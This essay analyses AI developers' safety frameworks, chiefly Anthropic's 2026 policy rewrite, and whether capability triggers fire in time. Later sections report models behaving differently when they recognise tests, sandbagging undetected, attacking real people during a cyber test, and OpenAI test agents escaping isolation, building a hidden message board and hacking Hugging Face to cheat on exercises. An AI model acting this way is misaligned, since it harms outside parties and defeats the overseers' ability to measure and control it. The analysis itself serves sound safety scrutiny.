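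The AI research threshold concerns a doubling in the rate of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, so effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate, a year would bring two years' growth, or 9 × 9 = 81 times. Version 3.4 clarifies that the overall rate must actually rise. If AI tools doubled the pace of research while a shortage of chips halved it, observed progress would look normal and this part of the test would not be met. Anthropic argues that such a trend might continue instead of accelerating. The opposing worry is that the hidden acceleration would appear all at once when the shortage ended. A separate test covers models able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost.

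### How version 3.0 divides the work

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. Its central table lists four dangerous capabilities and gives two sets of protections for each. The first is what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals, and the second is what it thinks the whole industry would need to do to keep the risk low. Anthropic wrote that, acting alone, it "cannot commit to following" the second set.

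The gap between the columns is widest for AI that can automate AI research. The industry column calls for a strong argument that nobody, including a hostile state or the company's own chief executive, could use the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model itself is unlikely to cause one. Anthropic expects this to require security close to the second-highest of RAND's standards. The company column consists mostly of work to be done: ambitious security research, central monitoring of AI development, systematic checks of the model's behavior, better attacks on its own safeguards, and published reports with outside review. These steps would help, but Anthropic could complete them all and still be unable to make the argument in the industry column, and under the old policy it would then have had to stop.

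A promise to delay remains in an appendix on competitors, and it applies in two situations. If Anthropic has a model above the AI research threshold, or will imminently have one, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead there is "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. If a single rival has a better safeguard, Anthropic must make "a significant effort" to match it, provided that this would be no more burdensome than it was for the rival, but it does not have to delay.

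That leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is probably the most dangerous case. The standards of proof also make a delay less likely. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and when progress is unpredictable, "clear evidence" that no rival will soon catch up is very hard to get. In version 3.1 it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but this only states an attitude, and it would be hard to show that Anthropic had failed to consider a pause.

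### Reports, reviewers and approval

Anthropic's commitments to the public are now mainly about disclosure. It must publish a risk report every three to six months covering all its released models and its more dangerous internal ones. Each report must state the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic must acknowledge a large risk even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If it goes ahead partly because rivals' models pose similar risks, while the risk across the industry is high, it must set out the comparison and describe what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

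The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each report and decide on any release or development that depends on it. If the argument about rivals plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the decision also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that is separate from the shareholders and helps choose the directors. This extra approval is a real check because the argument about rivals is the justification most open to abuse.

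An outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a model above the AI research threshold and the public version omits something a safety researcher would consider important. Since version 3.2, the Trust can also demand a review in other cases. The reviewing organization must not have a financial stake in Anthropic. It sees a nearly complete text and can publish its criticisms if it leaves out confidential details, but it can't block a release.

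Changes to Anthropic's policy are proposed by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so staff, customers and governments may not learn that a promise has been dropped until the day it stops applying.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds had turned out ambiguous, governments had done less than it hoped, and a single company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards.

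Anthropic gave biology as its example of ambiguity. Its models passed most of the quick tests, but the results couldn't establish whether the models were dangerous, and a long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported was also inconclusive. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. This uncertainty is a good reason to doubt that other companies or a government will act when a model crosses a threshold. It is a weaker reason for Anthropic to drop its own duty, since by its own account it had dealt with the uncertainty by adding the safeguards anyway.

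Even if a developer can't build the required safeguards, it can keep a promise to pause by pausing, which was the purpose of the promise. Being unable to build them therefore supports the change only if a pause by Anthropic alone would do little good or even some harm. Anthropic believes this. It argues that a pause would let careless developers set the pace and leave Anthropic unable to do safety research at the frontier.

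That is the main argument, and it is a serious one. Anthropic had already rejected a version of it in 2023, in the footnote about rivals' models. The main change by 2026 was political. Anthropic had hoped that governments would be ready to coordinate by the time the hardest safeguards were required, but it now described the political climate as anti-regulatory. It acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which a careful company pauses while careless ones race ahead, "has not yet arisen".

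### How close the old duty was

On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of two thresholds for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to write a detailed case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic published a report on that risk the same day, though it was not yet required to.

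So Anthropic could apparently satisfy the nearest clause, and the charge that it escaped a pause by days doesn't fit the record. The upper threshold, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, was more threatening, and it closely resembles the AI research threshold in the current policy. Anthropic said in a stock market filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the current threshold (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this finding on its rate of progress and the models it expected to build, and did not think its newest released model had met the threshold.

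METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it "plausible that they had crossed" the threshold already. Version 3.4, which narrowed that threshold, had taken effect on 8 July. Anthropic removed the unconditional duty to pause less than nine months before the kind of capability that would have tested it appeared, and was still adjusting the threshold's definition when the first models may have met it. This doesn't prove bad faith, since people usually find the faults in a definition when they try to apply it, and this one had real faults. But an outsider who relied on the 2023 text would have lost its protection shortly before needing it.

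### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objected that the rewrite "broke promises that many people relied upon when making important decisions". There is decent evidence that people had reason to rely on them. Anthropic had written of binding constraints, and it had singled out the pause when it described the policy to the British government. Staff may have relied on the promise to pause too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He doesn't name the policy there, but it was among the best known of those practices.

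*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defense of the change by an insider at Anthropic, replies that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers weren't adhering to similar ones. The post concedes that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast".

Both sides seem partly right. Anthropic had openly reserved the right to change the policy, so it probably did not violate the policy's wording by doing so. But it had advertised the promise to pause far more prominently than its right to amend it, and it gained trust, and perhaps employees, from readers who took the promise at face value. This suggests treating the amendment clause as part of the promise when judging other companies' commitments.

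Another defense is that the old promise was worth little because Anthropic would not have kept it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research institute that studies AI policy, argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't follow. A promise that can't be kept can do harm, because a government that believes developers will stop themselves has less reason to prepare to stop them. GovAI also feared that other companies would use Anthropic's retreat as an excuse for their own.

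Whether the trade was worthwhile depends on how likely the old promise was to lead to a real pause. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance was 30% while the public assumed 80%, and that under the new policy it is 15% and everybody knows it. The public can now plan better, but the chance of a pause has halved. If the chance had been 15% all along, Anthropic could have become more honest without making a pause less likely.

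The best evidence that the old promise had some effect comes from Anthropic. The company says the policy pushed it to develop stronger protections against biological and chemical misuse, because staff had to treat them as requirements for a launch. Anthropic also had options between a soft promise and one it couldn't keep. It could have promised to pause for a fixed period, say three months, or to pause unless the board and the Trust voted publicly to continue. Either would have set the company back much less than an open-ended halt and given outsiders something definite to check.

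### The roadmap since February

The Frontier Safety Roadmap became the means of pushing Anthropic to build safeguards. It is a public list of goals, most of them with dates, which Anthropic says "are not hard commitments". Anthropic may change them, though it will "strive to avoid" lowering a goal just because it couldn't meet it. Anthropic grades its own progress. Its log of updates showed the following as of 19 October 2026.

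| Goal | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Launch ambitious security research projects | Met by April |
| Finish the first phase of those projects | Moved from 15 May to 30 September; "broadly achieved" |
| Report on how long to keep user data for safety purposes | Met in March; Anthropic decided against a follow-up goal |
| Publish a roadmap for policymakers | Met by July |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside testers can | Met in October, ahead of the January 2027 target |
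| Uphold Claude's Constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave | Partly met, then retired |
| Investigate attacks automatically | Due 1 January 2027 |
| Keep central records of AI development and have AI check them | Due 1 January 2027 |
| Make a long list of security improvements | Due 1 July 2027; expanded in October |

This is a better record than one might expect from nonbinding goals. The jailbreak goal is the most convincing success because Anthropic had said in advance how it would measure success. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company had only "moderate confidence" in February that it would succeed. It then compared an automated system with the outsiders it pays to find flaws, using the same eight questions and three generations of its biological weapons filters. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations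 and tied it in the other. It took a day or two, while the outsiders' contests had run for weeks or months.

Other results depend more on Anthropic's own description. For the security research, Anthropic built prototypes of highly isolated computing environments but didn't focus as much on physical security. For the Constitution goal, it tested its arguments for the model's good behavior less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of training data against the Constitution because the checks had found nothing that existing reviews missed. Those explanations are sensible enough, but retiring the Constitution goal left the roadmap with no dated goal specifically for alignment (making models behave as intended) just as Anthropic was approaching its AI research threshold.

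A roadmap also handles surprises worse than an if-then commitment, because its deadlines are calendar dates. Under the old policy, a safeguard was due when the capability arrived, however early that was. In October, Anthropic still gave early 2027 as the soonest plausible date for AI that could dramatically accelerate research, and expected to have met most of its goals by then. It announced that it had met the threshold on 10 November, when the record-keeping system and the automated investigations were not due for another seven weeks and the security improvements were not due until the following July. Because the finding was based on expected models, there may still have been time to finish this work before they arrived, but the old policy would not have depended on that.

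The risk reports have been more informative than some critics expected. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how the August 2026 report disclosed an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters against biological weapons. The filters had not covered the platforms on which contractors rate its models, which about 50,000 people used. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi withdrew an earlier skepticism about such reports because Anthropic was revealing alarming things that it didn't have to. The gap opened in May 2025, when the policy still contained the promise to pause, so a firm promise did not ensure that the safeguards were running everywhere. The newer duty to report helped bring the failure to light.

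### A pause without a duty

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Version 3.4 allowed this pause but did not require it outside the two situations in the appendix. Defenders of the rewrite can fairly point out that the company paused without an unconditional duty to do so.

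This pause is narrower than the one Anthropic promised in 2023, which covered scaling models as well as deploying them. Anthropic chose when to start it and can choose when to end it. Amodei wants the industry to slow down but calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

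The pause had not led to a new version of the policy either. Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, two days after the announcement, but version 3.4 remained the current text. Tracking a framework therefore means checking the version number and the document itself as well as the date on the page.

### Whether other companies do the same

Like Anthropic, other AI developers have loosened their safety frameworks. Between them, the SaferAI team and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers noticed this at Google DeepMind, xAI, OpenAI and Meta. These companies were being watched closely, so the cases don't show how common loosening is across the industry. But they make the trend hard to explain by anything specific to Anthropic.

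Anthropic's openness may be less typical. It published its reasons at length and keeps its old versions online, while Google DeepMind and xAI gave no clear reasons for their changes. A company that quietly rewords its promise will attract less criticism than one that announces a retreat, so the amount of public criticism is a poor guide to which company has retreated furthest.

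## Would the trigger fire in time?

Even if a developer never revises its promise, the promise takes effect only when somebody finds that a model has reached the threshold. That finding has to come early enough for the developer to put safeguards in place before the model can do serious harm. Whether it comes in time depends on how fast dangerous capabilities grow and how well the tests measure them.

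People who call AI progress unpredictable may mean that nobody knows how fast capabilities will grow, in what order they will appear, or what form they will take. Uncertainty about speed is the easiest for developers to handle, because they can test more often and set lower thresholds. Uncertainty about order is harder, because most warning systems depend on a weaker version of a dangerous ability appearing before the full one, or on progress in one skill predicting progress in another.

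Capabilities don't always arrive in such an orderly way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on its September release, says that Astra met the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, but on a test of AI research skills it scored below even the level OpenAI associates with High. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, found that Astra set a record on its virology troubleshooting questions. On another biology test, Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (61.6% against 67.6%).

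A dangerous ability can also take an unexpected form. It might come from software that somebody else builds around a model after its release, for example to let it use tools or split a job into parts. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the British government's AI Security Institute published in December 2025, found that in late 2024 the best such software raised the average success rate on a set of programming tasks by almost 40% over the best models with only basic software around them. A developer that tested its model with basic software would have underestimated what customers could do with it. Some dangers are on no developer's list of thresholds, so no trigger exists for them.

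### Growth rates and forecasts

Researchers often measure progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks the model can complete half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that time horizons on software and research tasks have doubled about every 196 days overall and about every 131 days since 2023. If today's best model has a time horizon of one hour, the slower rate implies 3.6 hours in a year and the faster rate implies 6.9 hours. METR's older set of tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days for the period since 2023, so the choice of tasks can apparently change the estimate by about a month.

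Most of those tasks are harmless. UK AISI measures something closer to a dangerous capability, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete without help. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. It says it is unclear whether they mark the start of a faster trend.

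UK AISI described its November estimate of eight months as an upper bound and warned readers not to treat its report as a forecast, so it would be unfair to call the estimate a failed prediction. But developers have to plan with some number, and a developer that used eight months would have expected cyber time horizons to grow less than threefold in a year. At the February rate, they would grow almost sixfold. Even the February rate may have been too low. It applied to models with a limit on how much text they could process per task, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* explains, and an attacker with a larger budget could exceed that limit.

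Epoch AI, a research group, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

Developers have sometimes done better. Anthropic warned in 2023 of binding constraints within a year or two, and its stricter safeguards came into use twenty months later. That was a good forecast, but a window a year wide is little help in scheduling tests. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, it described test results from "the past few days" and a conclusion it had reached the night before. Under its framework, OpenAI relies on forecasts to decide when to test an unfinished model, so advance notice matters, and the announcement does not suggest that the company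 had much.

This record is short, and the cyber part covers only one year. But both cyber surprises were in the dangerous direction, with progress faster than expected, so a cautious developer would plan for a doubling time shorter than the latest estimate.

### How much margin a threshold needs

Suppose a model passes a threshold the day after a round of tests. If the developer tests every g months, it may not find out for g months. If it then needs s months to build the safeguards, up to g + s months go by before the protection is ready. A capability that doubles every d months will double (g + s)/d times in that period, so it grows by a factor of

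2^((g + s)/d).

The developer has to set its threshold below the level of real danger by at least the factor by which capability could grow between crossing the threshold and having safeguards ready. If tests are three months apart and safeguards take five months to build, that delay can be as long as eight months. Over eight months, the factor is 2 if capability doubles every eight months, 4 if it doubles every four and 16 if it doubles every two, so halving the doubling time squares the factor.

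The last column of the table below applies this to an invented case in which a model becomes dangerous once it can complete cyber tasks that take an expert 40 hours.

| Doubling time | Basis | Growth in eight months | Where the threshold must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | UK AISI, cyber tasks, November 2025 | 2.0 times | 20 hours |
| 6.4 months | METR, software tasks, whole period | 2.4 times | 17 hours |
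| 4.7 months | UK AISI, cyber tasks, February 2026 | 3.3 times | 12 hours |
| 4.3 months | METR, software tasks, since 2023 | 3.6 times | 11 hours |
| 4 months | Invented | 4 times | 10 hours |
| 2 months | Invented | 16 times | 2.5 hours |

Underestimating the speed of progress can use up the whole margin. Suppose the developer expects capability to double every eight months and sets the threshold at 20 hours, but it doubles every four months instead. In the worst case, the model reaches 40 hours in the fourth month and the safeguards are ready only in the eighth, when the model can do 80-hour tasks. For four months, the developer has a dangerous model without the promised protection, even though it tested on schedule and began work as soon as the trigger fired.

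Readers can often find g, the time between tests, in a framework's text. If safeguards take five months and the doubling time is 4.7 months, Anthropic's 2024 change from testing every three months to every six raised the necessary factor from 3.3 to 5.1.

The value of s is harder to estimate because it depends on the safeguard. OpenAI released Astra with stronger protections less than four weeks after announcing its doubts, though it had begun some of that work earlier. The security improvements on Anthropic's roadmap are due about sixteen months after the roadmap first appeared. With tests every three months and a doubling time of 4.7 months, a safeguard that takes one month needs a factor of about 1.8, and one that takes sixteen months needs a factor of about 16. A developer can reduce s by building safeguards before it needs them, which is a strong reason to write the standards early.

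The formula assumes that the developer keeps building and using better models while it works on the safeguards. If it stops when the trigger fires, s drops out and the factor is only 2^(g/d). With tests every three months and a four-month doubling time, the factor is 1.7 instead of 4. So a credible promise to halt provides much of the protection of a wide margin, at least for that company's own models. A company that drops that promise should arguably lower its thresholds to compensate.

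The calculation also assumes smooth growth. If a new model is j months ahead of the trend, this is roughly equivalent to adding j months to the delay, which makes the factor 2^((g + s + j)/d). With Epoch AI's figure of seven months for Mythos Preview and a four-month doubling time, the factor rises from 4 to about 13. The conversion is rough because Epoch AI's index doesn't measure task length, but it gives an idea of the scale. The larger problem is that nobody knew in advance that the model would be seven months ahead. If a jump is big enough, the first test to show that a model has passed the threshold will also show that it is already dangerous.

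Jumps can happen even when the underlying skills improve gradually. If an attack has ten independent steps that must all succeed, a model that manages each step 80% of the time completes the attack in 11% of attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds in 60%. A tester who looked only at the separate steps would see a modest improvement. In 2025, UK AISI found models at what resembled the earlier stage. They could retrieve the right DNA sequences for a laboratory design but struggled to complete the design from start to finish.

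### Tests that understate ability

A margin is useful only if the developer knows roughly how capable the model is. An evaluation records what a model did under particular conditions, and the same model may do better with more time, better tools or a more skillful user. UK AISI acknowledges that its results may generally underestimate the most a model can do.

Safety training can also hide a model's ability. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, and OpenAI treats 80%, the experts' score, as a warning. Astra scored 63%, but it declined to answer many questions fully, and a user who got past the refusals might have received correct answers. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%. Astra's true ability lies somewhere between the two scores, so whether it reaches the warning level depends on how refusals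 are counted.

Tests can also overstate what a model can do. Astra scored 100% on a public set of tasks that involve exploiting known software flaws, but OpenAI thinks the model's training data may have inflated the score, because the flaws were already public. OpenAI also retired a protein test, partly because some unfinished models had used a label in the test environment to work out how many answers were correct. False alarms are less dangerous than missed capabilities, but they give a company a reason to discount the next high score.

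### Tests that models outgrow

Once a model gets nearly everything right on a test, the test can't measure further improvement. OpenAI has retired both of the tests it used to identify High cyber capability for this reason. In biology, Astra passed the warning score on three of the four tests for High, and OpenAI thinks two of those three may no longer be informative. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes how UK AISI has built progressively harder tests since 2023 to keep up with models, and the institute has since found the latest models beginning to exceed those too.

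A saturated test is still good evidence that a model has passed the old threshold, but it is useless for judging how far away the next one is, which a developer needs to know to prepare in time. Saturation also makes growth rates harder to estimate, because the estimates depend heavily on the few remaining hard tasks. For example, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modeling mistake lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older models less.

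At a doubling time of 131 days, a 20% error corresponds to only about six weeks of progress. Delay in measuring may matter more. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, covers public models and warns that measurements may come some time after a release or not at all. Outside estimates like these are useful for checking a developer's assumptions about the speed of progress, but they come too late to serve as the trigger.

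Replacing the old tests creates another problem because someone has to decide what score on the new ones counts as dangerous. OpenAI now has four biology tests for Critical capability, three of them new. It set the warning scores for the new tests using internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it describes setting them as difficult. Astra was below the warning score on all four tests. It came closest on a test of predicting how changes to a harmless virus shell would work, where it scored 0.528 against a warning score of 0.600. Because the warning scores are provisional, the gap is weak evidence of how far Astra is from real danger.

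### Showing a danger and ruling one out

In cybersecurity, a developer can sometimes observe a dangerous capability directly, and one success is enough to show that a model has it. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and no guidance beyond the goal. After 29 hours, the model had found several unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to succeed against the official version.

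Failures are much weaker evidence that a model can't do a task than successes are that it can. If a model fails all 100 attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who could try 100 times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. This assumes the attacker is no better at using the model than the testers were.

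Even the cyber evidence left some room for argument. Irregular, an outside company that also tested Astra, saw it break into browsers, phones and cloud databases, but recorded no successful attack on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's threshold refers to "hardened" systems, so a company that wanted to avoid the Critical finding could have cited Irregular's result, though OpenAI did not.

No developer can stage such a demonstration in biology, so companies remain in what Anthropic calls a "zone of ambiguity", where they cannot argue convincingly that the risk is low or that it is high. The industry has no agreed way to resolve this. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, acknowledges that a single evaluation is unlikely to settle the question and that it remains unclear which combination of evidence would.

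The Frontier Model Forum also points out that every member's biological threshold depends on a word like "significant" or "meaningful", which leaves the developer to judge how much help is too much. Members also compare that help with different baselines. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 and Anthropic used the online resources of 2023, while Amazon and Meta used whatever else was publicly available at the time. A moving baseline could stop a trigger from ever firing, because each new model might be only slightly more useful than the public models before it, even if the latest one gives an amateur far more help than anyone could have had in 2021.

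### Models that recognize tests

AI models increasingly detect when they are being tested. This makes it harder to learn from a test how they would behave elsewhere, because they may behave better during the test, as a person might when they know an inspector is watching.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in tests of whether the model behaves as its developer intends, a pre-release version considered that it might be in such a test in 96% of cases.

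The figures for Astra are lower, but higher than those for the older GPT-5.5. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples when the model was set to reason at length, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At the maximum setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it concluded that the low rates of bad behavior it saw were not substantial evidence about whether Astra was well behaved.

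OpenAI found much less recognition when it replayed more than 54,000 real coding tasks from its own staff and let the models continue them. Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of these, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. All these percentages come from different tests that count different things, so they can't be used to rank Astra against Mythos 5.2. They suggest that tests built from real work give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. OpenAI also checked whether recognition could explain Astra's better conduct. Astra took 53% fewer seriously misaligned actions than its predecessor overall, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded every case in which either model had mentioned a test. That is somewhat reassuring, but a model might recognize a test without writing it down.

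Reliance depends on how much a model's behavior changes when it recognizes a test, and there is less evidence on this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 and found that awareness of a test shaped a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic published little about whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made.

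*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that measured the effect directly in one setting. Claude Fable 5.2, another Anthropic model, took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. When the instructions began with a sentence saying that the exercise measured behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). The work took a couple of days, and the author calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a recognizable test could make this kind of misconduct look about a fifth as common as it is.

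Recognizing that an action would harm real people doesn't always stop a model from taking it. In July 2026, during a UK AISI cyber test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that testers count bad behavior as important evidence even if the model appears to think nothing is real.

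Most capability thresholds concern what a model can do, so recognizing a test affects the result only if the model then does worse on purpose, which testers call "sandbagging". In 2025, UK AISI found that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but saw no evidence of any model doing so spontaneously. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Astra could sandbag when told to without being detected, even by monitoring designed to catch it. OpenAI did not report that Astra had done so in its real evaluations. Until recently, a developer could argue that a model trying to fail would probably be detected, but that argument is now much weaker for models like Astra.

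### Do the frameworks imply too much confidence?

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that problems like these undermine the whole approach. Their paper, part of a series from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reviews five frameworks, the newest from March 2025. They think building superintelligent AI now would most likely end in disaster, but their argument doesn't depend on that.

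Under an if-then commitment, a developer carries on unless a test reveals a danger. A test can reveal only the dangers somebody thought to look for, and its result shows only the minimum the model can do. Carrying on after a clean result is therefore reasonable only if the chance of having missed a danger is small. None of the five companies estimated that chance or said how much remaining risk it would accept. By proceeding anyway, each acts as if it knew the chance was low.

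Collman and colleagues find the same confidence in the companies' wording. A developer writes that it will act on models that "pose" severe risks, but it can act only on models it has assessed as posing them. They also note that OpenAI's first framework let the company investigate and overrule a worrying result but gave it no way to detect a falsely reassuring one.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 100 new models have a certain dangerous capability, and that the tests catch it 80% of the time and raise a false alarm for 10% of the harmless models. Then 4 dangerous models and 72 harmless ones pass, so about 5% of the models that pass are dangerous. If sandbagging or weak testing cuts the detection rate to 50%, 10 of the 82 models that pass are dangerous, or about 12%. In both cases a model that passes is less likely to be dangerous than an untested one, but a developer that hasn't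 estimated the detection rate doesn't know how much less likely. The five frameworks also did not specify whether even a 5% chance is acceptable.

Developers use safety margins, which can compensate for tests that understate ability if the margins are large enough. If the tests understate a capability by a factor of two, the margin from the earlier calculation has to double, so a developer with a four-month doubling time and an eight-month delay would need a factor of 8 instead of 4. But nobody has a good estimate of how much the tests understate ability. Anthropic dropped its fixed margin for much the same reason. This seems to support Collman and colleagues, since relying on a margin without knowing whether it is large enough is another form of the confidence they object to.

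Early-warning tests are another answer. Google DeepMind sets an alert level meant to catch a model that might reach the real threshold before the next round of tests. Several companies have tiers of thresholds for the same purpose. OpenAI's cybersecurity tiers came in the intended order, with about six months between its first High model and its announcement about Astra. That is much better than no warning, but less than the eight months of delay in the worked example. Collman and colleagues object that Google DeepMind assumes a warning will come first. They add that a model might be able to cause the same harm in several ways, such as through specialist knowledge or a general ability to learn and plan, and that a warning test for one of these could miss another.

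The most convincing reply is that developers can act when they cannot rule a danger out. This reverses the burden of proof, so a poor test leads to more caution. Developers have already acted on this basis. Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards in 2025 without having shown that they were necessary. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution, and in its August announcement about cyberattacks it used the same standard for its highest threshold. Collman and colleagues were writing about documents, and in these cases the companies behaved more cautiously than the documents' critics might have expected.

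Precaution becomes harder to sustain as tests saturate, though. A developer that can no longer rule out anything must either apply its strictest safeguards to every new model or go back to waiting for proof. In its report on Astra, OpenAI takes both approaches. For High capability in biology, where it had already built the safeguards, it acted on doubt. For Critical capability in biology, which would have required protections during development as well, it noted that Astra was below the provisional warning scores on all four tests and "therefore" concluded that it need not treat the model as Critical. That conclusion may well be correct, but Collman and colleagues criticize this kind of inference from a clean result.

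Collman and colleagues propose that developers publish numbers for the total risk they think they are creating, the rate at which their tests miss dangers and the risk they are willing to accept. They accept that these numbers would be guesses, but argue that publishing a guess allows others to criticize and improve it. Anthropic has since done part of this by reporting the risk that remains after safeguards, though in words such as "low" rather than numbers. Without a figure for missed dangers, an outsider's best clue is how a developer phrases its findings. "We cannot rule out this capability" and "we found no sign of this capability" can describe the same test results, but only a company that acts on the first will protect people from a danger its tests have missed.

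## What a written plan leaves out

Even a test that caught every danger would help only if somebody had written a rule for how to respond. A developer can follow its safety framework exactly and still cause a disaster if the document omits the danger, applies safeguards at the wrong stage of a model's life, or depends on staff and tools that the company doesn't have. The company may also have written the framework mainly to reassure people, in which case it will be little use in an emergency.

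Some omissions are deliberate. OpenAI's 2023 framework had thresholds for persuasion and would have rated a model Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, as Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). OpenAI explained that persuasion does not meet its criteria for severe harm. thezvi replies in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion may well need a response from society as a whole, but that this doesn't excuse OpenAI from responding too.

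Anthropic gave a different reason for leaving persuasion out of its 2025 policy, saying that nobody understood the capability well enough. Collman and colleagues object that a company could fairly omit a danger after showing that the risk was small, but not understanding the danger doesn't show that. Both companies may have been honest about their reasons. But in spring 2025, neither had a threshold for persuasion, so no test result on persuasion could have triggered a promised safeguard.

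Other dangers are missing from the plan because nobody has thought of them. According to Collman and colleagues, the oil industry separates "known" risks from "unknown" ones and investigates accidents and near misses to identify the unknown ones. OpenAI's first framework included a process for identifying unknown risks, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. In 2025, the SaferAI team gave OpenAI a score of zero for looking for such risks.

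### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how it happened. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models with ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises. Most of the trouble came from a research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI never meant to release. Each agent was supposed to work alone in an isolated environment with no internet access.

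The agents got around both restrictions. They turned a piece of shared internal software into a message board, found a way onto the internet, and searched other companies' systems for answers to their exercises. By 11 July they were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and they later took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. 93% of the exercises the agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved.

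Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". It was trying to cheat on a test. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorized but continued anyway, while others refused to take part.

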